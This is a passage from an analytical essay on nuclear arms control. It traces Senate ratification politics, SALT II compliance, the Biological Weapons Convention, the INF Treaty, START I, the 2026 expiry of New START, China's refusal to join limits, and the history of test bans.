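(1 − m) + g × m/(m + f).

The first part is what remains for everything else. The second is the country's share of whatever the two rivals are competing for, weighted by g, which is higher for hawks. Suppose both countries spend 20 per cent and could agree to cut to 10 per cent. With invented values of g, the formula gives:

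| | No treaty | Both cut | Rival cheats and stays at 20 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk (g = 0.8) | 1.200 | 1.300 | 1.167 |
| Dove (g = 0.45) | 1.025 | 1.125 | 1.050 |

A hawkish president gains from the treaty only if the rival complies, while a dovish president would rather cut spending even if the rival cheats. The president knows whether the rival is likely to comply, but the senator with the deciding vote does not. That senator can infer that the treaty is safe if a hawk signs it, but not if a dove does, because a dove might sign even if he expected the rival to cheat.

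A dovish president can solve this by winning over a hawkish, well-informed senator. The senator can demand something in return, usually more spending on weapons the treaty doesn't cover. Colleagues can still trust the endorsement, even knowing the president made concessions to get it, because the senator would have demanded much more to endorse a dangerous treaty.

The broader record supports this only modestly. Kreps and colleagues list 15 arms control agreements since 1945. The Senate eventually approved all nine that Republican presidents signed and four of the six that Democrats signed. The exceptions were SALT II and the test ban treaty that the Senate rejected in 1999. With so few cases, the difference could easily be luck. If two failures fell at random among the 15 agreements, there would be a one-in-seven chance that Democrats had signed both.

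The better evidence comes from two pairs of similar agreements. Nixon won consent for SALT I easily. He promised the military a new submarine and bomber, but Kissinger later said the administration was determined to build them anyway. For SALT II, Carter had to offer spending he didn't want. George W. Bush's 2002 treaty with Russia passed with no votes against it. To win approval of New START, which passed 71 to 26 in 2010, Barack Obama committed about $85 billion over ten years to modernising nuclear weapons and their production, more than he would have preferred.

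The treaties in each pair differed in more than the president's reputation. Relations with Moscow were much worse in 1979 than in 1972, and Russia had invaded Georgia between the two later treaties. Senators may also oppose a treaty to deny the other party a success, and in the model this is indistinguishable from hawkishness. Nunn's voting record is also a problem for the theory, since it places him slightly to the left of the deciding senator. Still, the details of the bargaining with Nunn, and later with Republican senators over New START, fit the theory well.

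The theory implies that an agreement can fail at home even when both governments want it and would keep it, if the president can't or won't make the concessions needed to win ratification. When he does make them, part of the competition moves to weapons outside the treaty. Kreps and colleagues expect political polarisation to increase the concessions needed and to push Democratic presidents towards agreements that avoid a two-thirds vote. They also assume in their model that both countries go on as before if the Senate refuses its consent, but that did not happen after 1980.

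### Why Reagan kept to a treaty he had condemned

Carter and Brezhnev each said he would respect the treaty's limits if the other did. Ronald Reagan had called SALT II "fatally flawed" in his 1980 campaign, but in 1982 he promised not to undercut it as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. He had no plans to ratify the treaty, so the promise was mainly political.

Reagan said he was complying to create a good atmosphere for new talks on deeper cuts. There were also military reasons to comply, because the Soviet Union's bigger missiles left it better placed to expand its arsenal quickly. In 1985 the Center for Defense Information, a Washington research group, estimated that without limits Moscow could add 4,000 more warheads than the United States by 1990, according to the Los Angeles Times' *President Criticized, Praised for Compliance on SALT*. Pentagon officials replied that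 it could add 2,000 even within the limits.

The Joint Chiefs were calmer. In 1985 they advised that two policies were acceptable, either continuing restraint or dropping the SALT limits and announcing independent American restraints (*Memorandum From the Acting Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (Kelley)*). They expected continued restraint to have little effect on American modernisation for two to three years. In 1986 their chairman, Admiral William Crowe, told Reagan that the limits had only a marginal effect on either side's military strength.

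That judgment appears in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Poindexter)*, a secret paper by John Poindexter, Reagan's national security adviser. Poindexter worried more about politics. He expected that if Reagan broke the limits without a strong military reason, it would become much harder to persuade Congress to keep paying for new missiles and European allies to keep accepting them on their soil.

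### What each side dismantled

The reductions to 2,400 and 2,250 depended on the treaty's entry into force, so the Soviet Union never made them. The two governments argued instead about whether the Soviet Union had stayed under 2,504, its total at the signing. The MIRV ceilings had more effect, because both sides were adding MIRVed missiles and eventually had to remove old ones to stay within the limits.

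The United States retired the missile submarine Sam Rayburn in 1985 as a new Trident submarine put to sea. The Rayburn carried 16 missiles with about ten warheads each. Two more submarines of its generation followed in 1986, when the next Trident would have pushed the United States over SALT II's limit of 1,200 launchers for multiple-warhead missiles. All three were old, and Poindexter noted that the Navy had long planned to retire the last two, whose reactors were running out of fuel.

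The Soviet Union scrapped older MIRVed missiles to make room for new ones. In a December 1985 newspaper report in Papers Past, the arms control analyst Michael Krepon pointed out that it also dismantled launchers for the single-warhead SS-11 and some Bison bombers. American officials said the Soviet total of launchers and bombers was still slightly over 2,504, because they didn't accept that Moscow had turned other Bisons into tankers.

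### The alleged violations

Reagan's main complaint was about a mobile missile, the SS-25. Moscow had already declared another missile, the SS-24, as its one permitted new type, and said that the SS-25 was only a modernised SS-13. Washington thought the SS-25's throw-weight was far too large for it to count as a modernised SS-13. Soviet engineers were also encrypting most of their telemetry, which made such disputes harder to settle. The treaty banned encryption only where it impeded verification, and the two sides disagreed about when it did.

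The charges were serious and the SS-25 was a substantial new weapon, but there was evidence of compliance as well as cheating. Poindexter told Reagan privately that the Soviet Union was still dismantling MIRVed systems according to SALT procedures. One American official quoted in the 1985 newspaper report called the administration's public account of Soviet violations a "political document" that was not balanced.

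In 1986 the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, wanted to keep the two old submarines and break the limits immediately. The secretary of state, George Shultz, opposed exceeding them. Reagan retired the submarines but announced on 27 May that future American forces would depend on the Soviet threat and no longer on SALT. On 28 November, according to the Office of the Historian's *National Security Decision Directive 260*, the Air Force deployed its 131st bomber equipped for cruise missiles, which put the United States over the treaty's limit of 1,320.

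The United States left the treaty's limits the first time that staying within them would have required a significant sacrifice. Until November, Washington had been able to comply by scrapping submarines near the end of their lives. That month it had none due for retirement, so complying would probably have meant delaying the bombers or giving up Minuteman III missiles it wanted to keep.

### Whether the arsenals then surged

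The great Soviet expansion that supporters of the treaty had feared did not come after Reagan ended American observance. At the time, he said he expected no appreciable growth in the number of American weapons. He also promised not to deploy more launchers and bombers, or more ballistic missile warheads, than the Soviet Union. In September 1990, the Soviet Union had 2,500 launchers and bombers and the United States had 2,246, according to the count the two governments made for START I, the treaty that replaced SALT II. Both figures were slightly below those of 1979. Reagan had put Soviet ballistic missile warheads at over 9,000 in 1986, and in 1990 there were about 9,400.

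One explanation is that SALT II had never constrained either side much. Asman argued in 1983 that there was no reason to think Moscow would have built more without it. Eric Edelman, a former Pentagon official, wrote in 2021 for the think tank CSBA that arms control often approved programmes both sides were pursuing for other reasons. The American record up to 1986 fits this explanation well. So does the increase in Soviet ballistic missile warheads, which the treaty allowed to rise from about 7,000 to over 9,000 while it was being observed.

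But the years after 1986 are a poor test of what would have happened without limits in 1980. By 1986 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, wanted deep cuts, his economy was in trouble, and both governments were negotiating treaties that a sudden build-up would have endangered. Earlier, when relations were at their worst, Soviet forces grew to within a few launchers of the 820 and 1,200 ceilings and stayed under them. The negotiators may have set those ceilings to match Soviet plans, but that would not explain why Moscow also scrapped MIRVed missiles it could have kept. The treaty therefore probably restrained Soviet launchers somewhat and warheads much less.

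Ratification seems to have mattered more to whether a country left a treaty than to whether it complied. In 1986 Reagan was accusing the Soviet Union of violating both SALT II and the ABM Treaty. He ended American observance of SALT II with an announcement, stressing that the Senate had never approved it. He stayed in the ABM Treaty, which was legally in force and which Congress defended. The comparison isn't perfect, because he had bombers ready to convert but no missile defence ready to deploy.

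## Missile treaties with inspectors and a weapons ban without them

The SALT agreements limited silos and submarines, which each side could count by satellite. In April 1972, six weeks before signing SALT I, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons. Satellites could not detect these weapons, and the convention has no inspections. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its germ-weapons programme after joining. Yet in 1987 it agreed to let American inspectors into its missile bases.

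### The ban without inspectors

President Nixon had given up American biological weapons in November 1969, without waiting for a treaty. His advisers thought germs were slow and unpredictable weapons, and that the United States didn't need them because it had nuclear ones. The United States therefore lost very little by joining the convention. The Senate approved it unanimously in December 1974, and it entered into force the following March.

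Under the Biological Weapons Convention, a government that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Around the time it joined the convention, Moscow set up Biopreparat, an organisation that made vaccines and medicines but also developed plague, anthrax and smallpox as weapons. At its height the Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people living downwind. Moscow blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the real cause but couldn't prove it, and some respected American scientists found the Soviet story plausible. The best evidence came from people rather than sensors. Vladimir Pasechnik, who had run one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989, and Russia's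 president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the programme's existence in 1992.

The Soviet Union probably gained little from its germ weapons program, since it already had thousands of nuclear warheads. But even a small gain is enough to tempt a country to cheat when it is unlikely to be caught and has little to fear if it is. From outside, the program looked like ordinary medical research. And because the United States didn't want its germ weapons back, exposure would not have started an arms race that Moscow feared.

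Governments later tried to add inspections. After six years of talks, the United States rejected a draft in July 2001, saying it would fail to catch cheats while exposing American biodefence work and companies' trade secrets. This was the same transparency–security trade-off, but it also involved commercial secrets. The convention now has more than 180 member countries but still has no inspectors.

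### How inspections became acceptable

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a missile that carried three warheads and could reach all of Western Europe. The United States responded by putting its own medium-range missiles in Europe from 1983. Both sides carried these missiles on road vehicles, so satellites alone couldn't verify a treaty on them. A satellite might photograph an SS-20 launcher in a forest on Monday and another 200 kilometres away on Friday, and analysts couldn't be sure whether they had seen two launchers or the same one twice.

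Early in 1987 the Reagan administration proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections, under which neither side could refuse a visit to any place the other named. Some American officials expected Moscow to reject the idea, as it had most inspection proposals since the 1940s. But Gorbachev was willing to accept far more openness than his predecessors, and that summer his negotiators indicated they could agree if the same rules applied to American sites.

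The United States then had to consider the prospect of Soviet inspectors visiting its own intelligence facilities and factories that built secret aircraft. Private companies owned many of the factories, and it was unclear whether the government could legally force them to admit inspectors. In August the United States replaced the proposal with a narrower one.

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 8 December 1987. It banned all ground-launched missiles, nuclear or conventional, with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors could visit only places on agreed lists, mainly bases, depots and repair sites connected with the banned missiles. They checked the initial declarations and watched the missiles being destroyed. Each side could also make up to 185 short-notice visits over 13 years, with limits of 20 a year for the first three years,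 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five.

Each side also kept a permanent team outside one of the other's factories. The Americans chose Votkinsk, near the Urals, because the plant there had assembled the banned SS-20 and still made the SS-25, a long-range missile that the treaty allowed. The two had similar first stages, so an SS-20 could have left the plant disguised as an SS-25. American inspectors lived beside the gate, measured large loads as they came out and later X-rayed some of them, but they didn't enter the plant. Soviet inspectors had a similar post at a rocket-motor plant in Utah. The inspectors could check for the banned missile while seeing little else, which reduced the trade-off between transparency and security.

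A complete ban also made narrower inspections good enough. Under an earlier plan, each side would have kept 100 warheads on these missiles outside Europe, and inspectors would have had to establish whether a missile they found was one of those permitted. After Gorbachev agreed in July 1987 to give up the remaining missiles, any missile found anywhere would be a violation, and soldiers could no longer openly test the weapons or train with them.

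This seems to conflict with Coe and Vaynman's argument that a total ban needs more monitoring than a generous limit. But both superpowers still had about 10,000 or more long-range warheads, many of which could hit the same targets, so a few hidden SS-20s would not have changed the balance much. A ban on one type of weapon is easier to accept when both sides keep plenty of others.

The Senate approved the treaty on 27 May 1988 by 93 votes to 5. By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American. This was a large change from what both sides had been doing, unlike the launcher freeze of 1972.

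### Why the INF Treaty ended

The inspections stopped in 2001, as the treaty provided. Some years later, according to American intelligence officials, Russia started testing a new cruise missile, the 9M729, in a way meant to hide its purpose. It fired the missile over long distances from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for weapons intended for ships or aircraft. It also fired the missile over shorter distances from a mobile launcher. Together, the tests allowed Russia to develop a mobile missile with a range the treaty banned.

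The Obama administration made the accusation public in 2014. Moscow denied it and said that American missile-defence launchers in Europe could fire banned cruise missiles. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that debris found in Ukraine early this year confirmed that Russia had used the 9M729 in the war there. Debris alone doesn't show how far the missile was designed to fly, but the American charge was detailed and consistent over several years and was probably right.

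China had never been bound by the treaty. In 2017 Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, told Congress that about 95 per cent of China's land-based missiles would have violated it if China had been a member. The first Trump administration cited Russian cheating and Chinese missiles when it decided to leave, and the United States withdrew on 2 August 2019. Just over two weeks later it tested a ground-launched cruise missile that the treaty would have banned.

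Monitoring worked reasonably well even without inspectors, since Washington found out about the missile and complained for years. It was slow to do more because leaving the treaty would have freed Russia to deploy the missile openly, while the United States had nothing similar ready. The growth of China's missile force gradually weakened the case for staying, because American commanders now wanted such weapons in Asia whatever Russia did. China's missiles alone might not have ended the treaty, but they gave Washington much less reason to save it.

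### START I and the claim that Washington sought primacy

The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), which Gorbachev and President George H. W. Bush signed in July 1991, extended inspections to long-range weapons. It allowed each side 6,000 warheads under its counting rules, on no more than 1,600 missiles and bombers. At most 4,900 of those warheads could be on ballistic missiles, about half as many as the Soviet Union had on them in 1990. The Soviet heavy missiles that had worried critics of SALT II fell from 308 to 154.

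The Soviet Union broke up five months after the signing, leaving its weapons in four of the new states. The treaty entered into force only in December 1994, after Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had agreed to give theirs up. It then ran for its full fifteen years.

Cameron's *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) argues that the United States used the language of strategic stability to tip the balance in its own favour in START I, a treaty many historians regard as a triumph of cooperation. By American estimates for 1980, the Soviet Union had 75 per cent of its long-range warheads on land-based missiles, while the United States had 24 per cent on land-based missiles and half on submarines. Cuts to land-based missiles therefore weakened the Soviet Union more. Moscow also invoked stability, but to seek limits on missile defence and accurate new offensive weapons, where the United States was ahead. Cameron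 finds that the final treaty mostly followed the American view of stability and left those weapons relatively unrestricted.

The cuts to heavy missiles are weak evidence for this. A silo missile with ten warheads threatens the other side's silos and is a tempting target itself, so anyone following Schelling would also have wanted fewer of them. The treaty's omissions are stronger evidence for Cameron's case. If the only aim had been to make both forces safe from attack, the negotiators should have given similar attention to accurate submarine missiles and missile defences.

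If he is right, then for fifteen years Russia kept to an agreement that favoured its rival. The most likely reason is that it couldn't afford an arms race. Its economy shrank sharply in the 1990s, and many of its missiles were reaching the end of their service lives. A country in that position may ask for different terms once it recovers.

### New START and what it cost to ratify

In April 2010 Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START. Knox (2026), in *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits*, counts it as the eighth agreement limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear forces since 1972. It set three limits for each side:

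- 1,550 deployed warheads;
- 700 deployed missiles and bombers;
- 800 launchers and bombers in all, deployed or not.

The third limit was meant to prevent breakout, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. Without it, a country could have kept hundreds of spare launchers and quickly brought them into service. The treaty didn't cover short-range nuclear weapons, of which Russia has far more than the United States.

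The Senate approved New START on 22 December 2010 by 71 votes to 26, with 13 Republicans in favour. To win those votes, Obama had committed $85 billion to nuclear modernisation, as Kreps and colleagues describe. He also assured senators in writing that the treaty would not stop American missile defences in Europe. Jon Kyl of Arizona, the Republican who had bargained hardest over the money, still voted against the treaty. The treaty entered into force on 5 February 2011, and both countries met the limits by the deadline seven years later.

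SALT II had counted warheads by missile type, but under New START inspectors counted the actual warheads. Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, the inspectors chose a missile, and the crew showed them its front end with covers over the warheads. The inspectors could count the warheads without learning their exact shape, which might have revealed something about the design. If the number differed from the one declared, the host had to explain.

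The two sides also exchanged full data on their forces twice a year and told each other when missiles and bombers moved or changed status. Matt Korda of the Federation of American Scientists says in NPR's *The U.S. and Russia have no limits on nuclear weapons* (2026) that they sent more than 25,000 of these notifications over the life of the treaty. An inspector who found a missile in the wrong place could check that week's records. A side that cheated would have had to falsify its records, its bases and the movements between them consistently.

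### The slow loss of monitoring

Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. The treaty was due to expire in February 2021. In the last months of his first term, President Trump offered a short extension if Russia accepted new verification and a freeze on all warheads, but Russia refused. His successor, Joe Biden, agreed with Vladimir Putin on the full five-year extension the treaty allowed.

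In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation. He said Russia couldn't admit American inspectors while Washington and its allies were seeking Russia's defeat in Ukraine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends*. His objection resembles Khrushchev's about the mouse and the cheese, except that by 2023 Ukraine was using Western help to strike Russian air bases. A month later a senior Russian diplomat said Moscow had stopped sharing information about its nuclear forces (Isachenkov 2023, *Russia stops sharing missile test info with US, opens drills*). The United States stopped sharing its own data in response, but both governments said they would keep to the numerical limits.

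In its last declaration under the treaty, for 1 September 2022, Russia reported 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit of 1,550. The State Department judged with high confidence that Russia did not exceed the treaty's limits on a large scale in 2024, but thought it might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for part of the year. Without inspectors, American intelligence could therefore rule out a large violation but not a small one. A small excess had almost no military value when each side was allowed 1,550 warheads.

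When Trump later said that Russia was "grossly" violating the treaty, he was right that it wasn't exchanging data or admitting inspectors as required, but the evidence on weapons numbers doesn't support him. In 2023 Republicans on the House Armed Services Committee had already argued that an agreement nobody could enforce did nothing for American security. That is a good reason not to rely on such an agreement for long, but a weaker reason to give up limits that the other side appears to be keeping.

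### Putin's offer and the end of the limits

New START could be extended only once, so it had to expire in 2026. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep its main limits for another year, without verification, if the United States did the same. A similar arrangement had kept the SALT I limits in place after 1977. Trump told a reporter that Putin's offer sounded like a good idea, but he gave no formal reply before the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

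That day he wrote that nuclear experts should work on a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" instead of extending the old one. Kristensen and colleagues record that Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, then explicitly rejected the Russian offer. Russia said afterwards that it would stay within the limits as long as the United States did, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons*. The two largest arsenals had no shared limit for the first time since 1972, apart from a few gaps between agreements when both sides voluntarily showed restraint.

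*(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while talks continued, but neither president confirmed one. When the six months ended in August, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) that Washington had refused dialogue under present conditions.

Both countries could add warheads fairly quickly because they had met the treaty's limits partly by leaving space empty on their missiles. The estimates below of how many warheads each could add come from the Federation of American Scientists, and the times also draw on work by Kristensen and colleagues.

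| Weapons | Warheads the US could add | Warheads Russia could add | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | up to 400 | about 400 | up to several years |
| Submarine missiles | 400 to 500 in practice | 200 to 300 | many months |
| Bombers | up to 800 | hundreds | days or weeks |

If both sides expanded as much as they could, their deployed arsenals might nearly double. But neither would gain much, because each could respond to the other's increase and most submarines at sea would survive an attack. The table therefore gives some reason to think that voluntary restraint could hold for a while. However, the two sides can no longer count each other's warheads, so each may assume the worst and fill its missiles with warheads as a precaution.

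There is little public evidence that this has happened on a large scale. Kristensen and colleagues thought in the spring that Russia was still below the treaty limits. Their estimate of about 1,800 deployed Russian warheads is higher than the treaty limit partly because it includes weapons stored at bomber bases, which New START didn't count. The United States tested a Minuteman III with two unarmed re-entry vehicles in March, according to Defense Daily's *Two Re-Entry Vehicles Featured In Latest Minuteman III Test, AFGSC Says*. Every Minuteman missile on duty had been carrying one warhead, and the test doesn't show that this has changed.

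A brief item in Semafor's *US weighs expanding its nuclear weapons arsenal* (2026) reported in February that the US Navy had begun putting more missiles on some submarines. The Navy had closed four launch tubes on each submarine because of New START. Congress had provided $62 million to reopen them, but only for work after 1 March, and the Federation of American Scientists expected the job to take months or years, so the report may have described preparations rather than loaded missiles. On 28 October, Balzer (2026), in *A Note on Uploading Nuclear Warheads*, was still arguing that the administration would be right to add warheads.

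### Why China refuses

The main American objection to extending New START was that it left out China. The secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said real arms control was impossible without China "because of their vast and rapidly growing stockpile". The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that the United States can no longer deter its enemies and protect its allies under limits set in 2010, because China is expanding its arsenal at a pace not seen for half a century and Russia has many weapons the treaty never covered.

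China had about 620 warheads in July 2026, according to an Arms Control Association estimate quoted in Mint's *US, China discuss visits to nuclear sites*. The Pentagon expects it to have 1,000 by 2030. The United States has about 3,700 in its stockpile and Russia about 4,400. China's foreign ministry says China's forces are "not at all on the same scale" and that it won't join disarmament talks at this stage. According to Kyiv Independent's *New START expires, frees US, Russia from decades of nuclear arms restrictions* (2026), China's condition is that the United States and Russia make substantial cuts first.

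No simple formula would suit all three countries. A freeze at present levels would hold China to about a sixth of the American stockpile, and Japan eventually rejected even a limit of 60 per cent of the American fleet. Beijing has the same reason to refuse a freeze as Moscow had in 1964, when the Soviet Union was behind and catching up. An equal ceiling of 1,550 deployed warheads would look fairer but let China more than double its whole arsenal, which Washington wants to prevent. A ceiling in between would require China to accept a permanently lower rank, probably in return for something else.

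It isn't clear what the United States would offer. The Federation of American Scientists suggests limits on Golden Dome, Trump's planned missile-defence system, which would put some interceptors in space. China has good reason to care about such limits, since missile defences work best against a small retaliatory strike. In May 2026 Xi Jinping and Putin jointly declared that the system threatened strategic stability (The Kathmandu Post, *Xi and Putin unite in criticism of US*, 2026).

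Inspections would also be riskier for China than for the others, because they could reveal where to strike a small force, as Moscow feared in 1964. This risk should shrink as China's force grows, but China may also have political objections that would remain. It suspended talks on nuclear stability in 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan and trade restrictions. Gerald Brown of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in Scripps News' *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*, thinks Beijing has treated nuclear talks mainly as a way to win concessions on Taiwan.

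China also benefits from limits it hasn't joined. It urged Washington to accept Putin's offer, which would have capped the two larger arsenals while China's continued to grow. Russia says that if a new treaty includes China, it should also include Britain and France, America's nuclear-armed allies. That demand is older than the argument about China, since Moscow tried to get compensation for British and French submarines in 1972.

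### Site visits and the Shenzhen declaration

In October 2026, CNN reported that American and Chinese officials had discussed visiting each other's nuclear sites. According to the version carried by Scripps News, the talks were informal and preliminary, and one source said Chinese officials had raised the idea first. The two sides had talked about American national laboratories and their Chinese equivalents. The United States, which accuses China of a secret nuclear test in 2020, was also open to discussing test sites.

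Visits like these might be useful even though there is no limit for them to verify and China still refused to discuss one. A visit to a laboratory reveals little about where missiles are, so China could allow it at much less risk than an inspection of its bases. Paul Dean, a former American arms control official, thought the visits could prepare the way for more serious work. Other former officials suspected Beijing had suggested the visits to create a good mood before a summit.

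Trump, Xi and Putin held that summit in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November 2026. Their joint statement, printed in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four short points. In the last, the leaders reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. They set no limits or timetable.

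All three countries, with Britain and France, had already used the first phrase in the White House's *P5 Statement on Preventing Nuclear War and Avoiding Arms Races* (2022), seven weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine. Putin said that the Shenzhen declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The promise of a three-way dialogue is more than China had offered before, but reducing risks could mean hotlines and warnings of missile tests, which wouldn't require any country to stop building.

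### Can two rivals keep a balance while a third grows?

The United States cannot have as many warheads as Russia and China combined if Russia insists on having as many as the United States. Suppose Russia has 1,550 deployed warheads and China has 600. The United States would then need 2,150. If Russia also builds up to 2,150, the United States would need 2,750, and each further round would add another 600.

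Washington could instead define its needs by how many of its warheads would survive an attack and still be able to retaliate. To take invented numbers, it might want 600 survivors, enough to deter both rivals at once. If 40 per cent of a force at the limit of 1,550 would survive a Russian attack, 620 warheads would be left, and the limit is high enough. If China's force grew until only 30 per cent would survive a joint attack, just 465 would be left. The United States could then build up to 2,000 warheads, which would break parity with Russia, or it could stay within the limit by keeping more submarines at sea, so that about 39 per cent of its force would survive. A third power therefore need not upset the balance as soon as it starts to grow.

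A growing power outside the treaty does make cheating harder to deter. In the first example from the simple game, deterring cheating on a freeze worth 3 a year took an 11 per cent yearly chance of detection. If China's growth lowers the freeze's value to the United States to 2 and nothing else changes, the required chance rises to 33 per cent. At a value of 1.5, it rises to 78 per cent. New START was losing value to Washington while also losing the inspections and data exchanges that made cheating easy to detect.

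Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators for New START, still thought the limits were worth keeping for another year. She told senators that this would not interfere with the response to China and would save the United States from facing a rapid Russian build-up at the same time, according to The War Zone's *What the Sunset of Key U.S.-Russia Nuclear Deal Could Mean*. Charles Richard, a former head of US Strategic Command, disagreed at the same hearing, according to CBS News' *Last arms control treaty limiting U.S., Russian nuclear weapons expires*. Gottemoeller seems to have had the better argument about a single year. Loading American land-based missiles with all the warheads they can carry would take a long time anyway, and China is years from matching either the American or the Russian force. Her argument weakens the longer the limits last and the more China builds.

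The London naval treaty of 1930 addressed this problem by letting the United States, Britain or Japan exceed its limits on cruisers and other smaller warships if a country outside those limits built enough to threaten it. The other two could then increase their own fleets in proportion. Washington and Moscow could similarly agree to keep their present limits until China passed a stated number of warheads. They would need to agree on how many warheads China had, which would be hard without China's help. Russia, which doesn't regard China as an enemy, would also have to accept a rule that let the United States build more in response to China.

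## The Comprehensive Test Ban, signed in 1996 and still not in force

Since New START expired, the most important nuclear restraint that the United States, Russia and China still share has been on testing. None of them has announced a nuclear explosion since 1996. All three have signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans such explosions, but it has never entered into force and does not bind them.

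Governments test nuclear weapons mainly to find out whether a new design works, and sometimes to check an old one. A test ban therefore makes new kinds of weapons much harder to develop, though it doesn't limit how many weapons a country has.

### The first moratorium and the partial ban

In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific showered a Japanese fishing boat with radioactive ash, and protests against fallout spread around the world. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing late in 1958 while they negotiated a ban. They had signed no agreement and had not settled how to check that the others had stopped. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower said the United States was free to resume testing but would give notice first. France, which had not joined the moratorium, exploded its first bomb in February 1960.

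At the end of August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing. It exploded a bomb on 1 September and more than 50 others in little over two months, including the largest ever, at about 50 megatons. A series on that scale takes months to set up, so Soviet engineers must have been preparing it during the test-ban talks. The United States resumed underground tests within about two weeks but did not resume atmospheric tests until April 1962.

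This was a case of breakout, but it didn't give Moscow a decisive lead. American weapons were already more advanced, and the United States ran a large test series of its own in 1962. The episode convinced many Americans that their country should never again stop testing without keeping its laboratories and test site ready to resume.

The negotiators could not agree on how to verify a ban on underground tests. Distant sensors could not always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. By early 1963 it was asking for seven visits a year, but Khrushchev, who suspected spying, offered no more than three. The Partial Test Ban Treaty, signed that August, therefore banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. It needed no inspectors, because aircraft could collect the debris from a test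 in the open air.

The Senate approved the Partial Test Ban Treaty in September 1963 by 80 votes to 19, after President Kennedy had promised the Joint Chiefs a vigorous programme of underground tests. IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026) points out that the nuclear powers then continued to develop new weapons underground. The United States and the Soviet Union each conducted most of their tests after 1963. The treaty greatly benefited public health but did much less to slow the arms race. France and China refused to sign it and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980.

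### A threshold that waited sixteen years

In July 1974 Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which set a limit of 150 kilotons, about ten times the explosive force of the Hiroshima bomb, on underground weapons tests from March 1976. Both governments said in 1976 that they would observe the limit, although the Senate did not approve the treaty until 1990.

The delay was largely due to the difficulty of measuring Soviet tests. Analysts estimated the size of a test from the strength of its seismic waves. The rock under the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, carries these waves better than the rock under Nevada, so an explosion there looked bigger than an equal one in the United States. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of likely violations, based partly on estimates that did not correct enough for this difference.

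In 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure one of its tests from close by. Two years later the governments agreed on rules for measuring large tests on site, and the US Senate approved the treaty by 98 votes to none. It entered into force on 11 December 1990, seven weeks after the last Soviet test. The Soviet Union therefore never tested a weapon while the treaty was legally in force, but it had apparently stayed at or close to the limit for the previous fourteen years.

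### From separate moratoria to a treaty

The last Soviet nuclear test, on 24 October 1990, set off eight devices in the Arctic with a combined yield of 70 kilotons (Comănescu 2026, *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global*). Local protests then helped to close the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, where 456 tests had taken place, according to The Korea Times (*UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*). Gorbachev announced a moratorium on testing in October 1991.

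A year later Congress imposed a testing moratorium on a reluctant President George H. W. Bush. *Two Nuclear Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Kimball 2026) recounts that engineers in Nevada had nearly finished preparing a joint American-British test called Icecap. The moratorium made the United States give up something it had planned to do, so it had some of the depth that Downs and colleagues look for. France and China each ran a last series of tests before stopping in 1996.

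Formal talks on a complete ban began in 1994 at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which can adopt a text only by consensus. India objected, so supporters took the treaty to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September 1996.

The treaty bans all nuclear explosions, however small, but doesn't define "explosion". According to *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Rusten, 2026), the negotiators agreed that it means any self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction. In a chain reaction, each splitting atom releases particles that can split others. If 100 splits cause 90 more, the reaction is subcritical and dies out. If they cause 110, it is supercritical and grows until the device blows itself apart.

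The treaty's zero-yield rule allows experiments that squeeze plutonium with ordinary explosives as long as the reaction stays subcritical. The United States, Russia and China still do weapons work at their old test sites. The rule is physically clear but hard to check from outside, because an experiment just below the limit looks much like one just above it.

To enter into force, the treaty needs ratification by 44 named states, all of which had nuclear power or research reactors and took part in the negotiations. The list was meant to bring in every country that might soon be able to build a bomb, but it also allows any one of the 44 to keep the treaty from entering into force.

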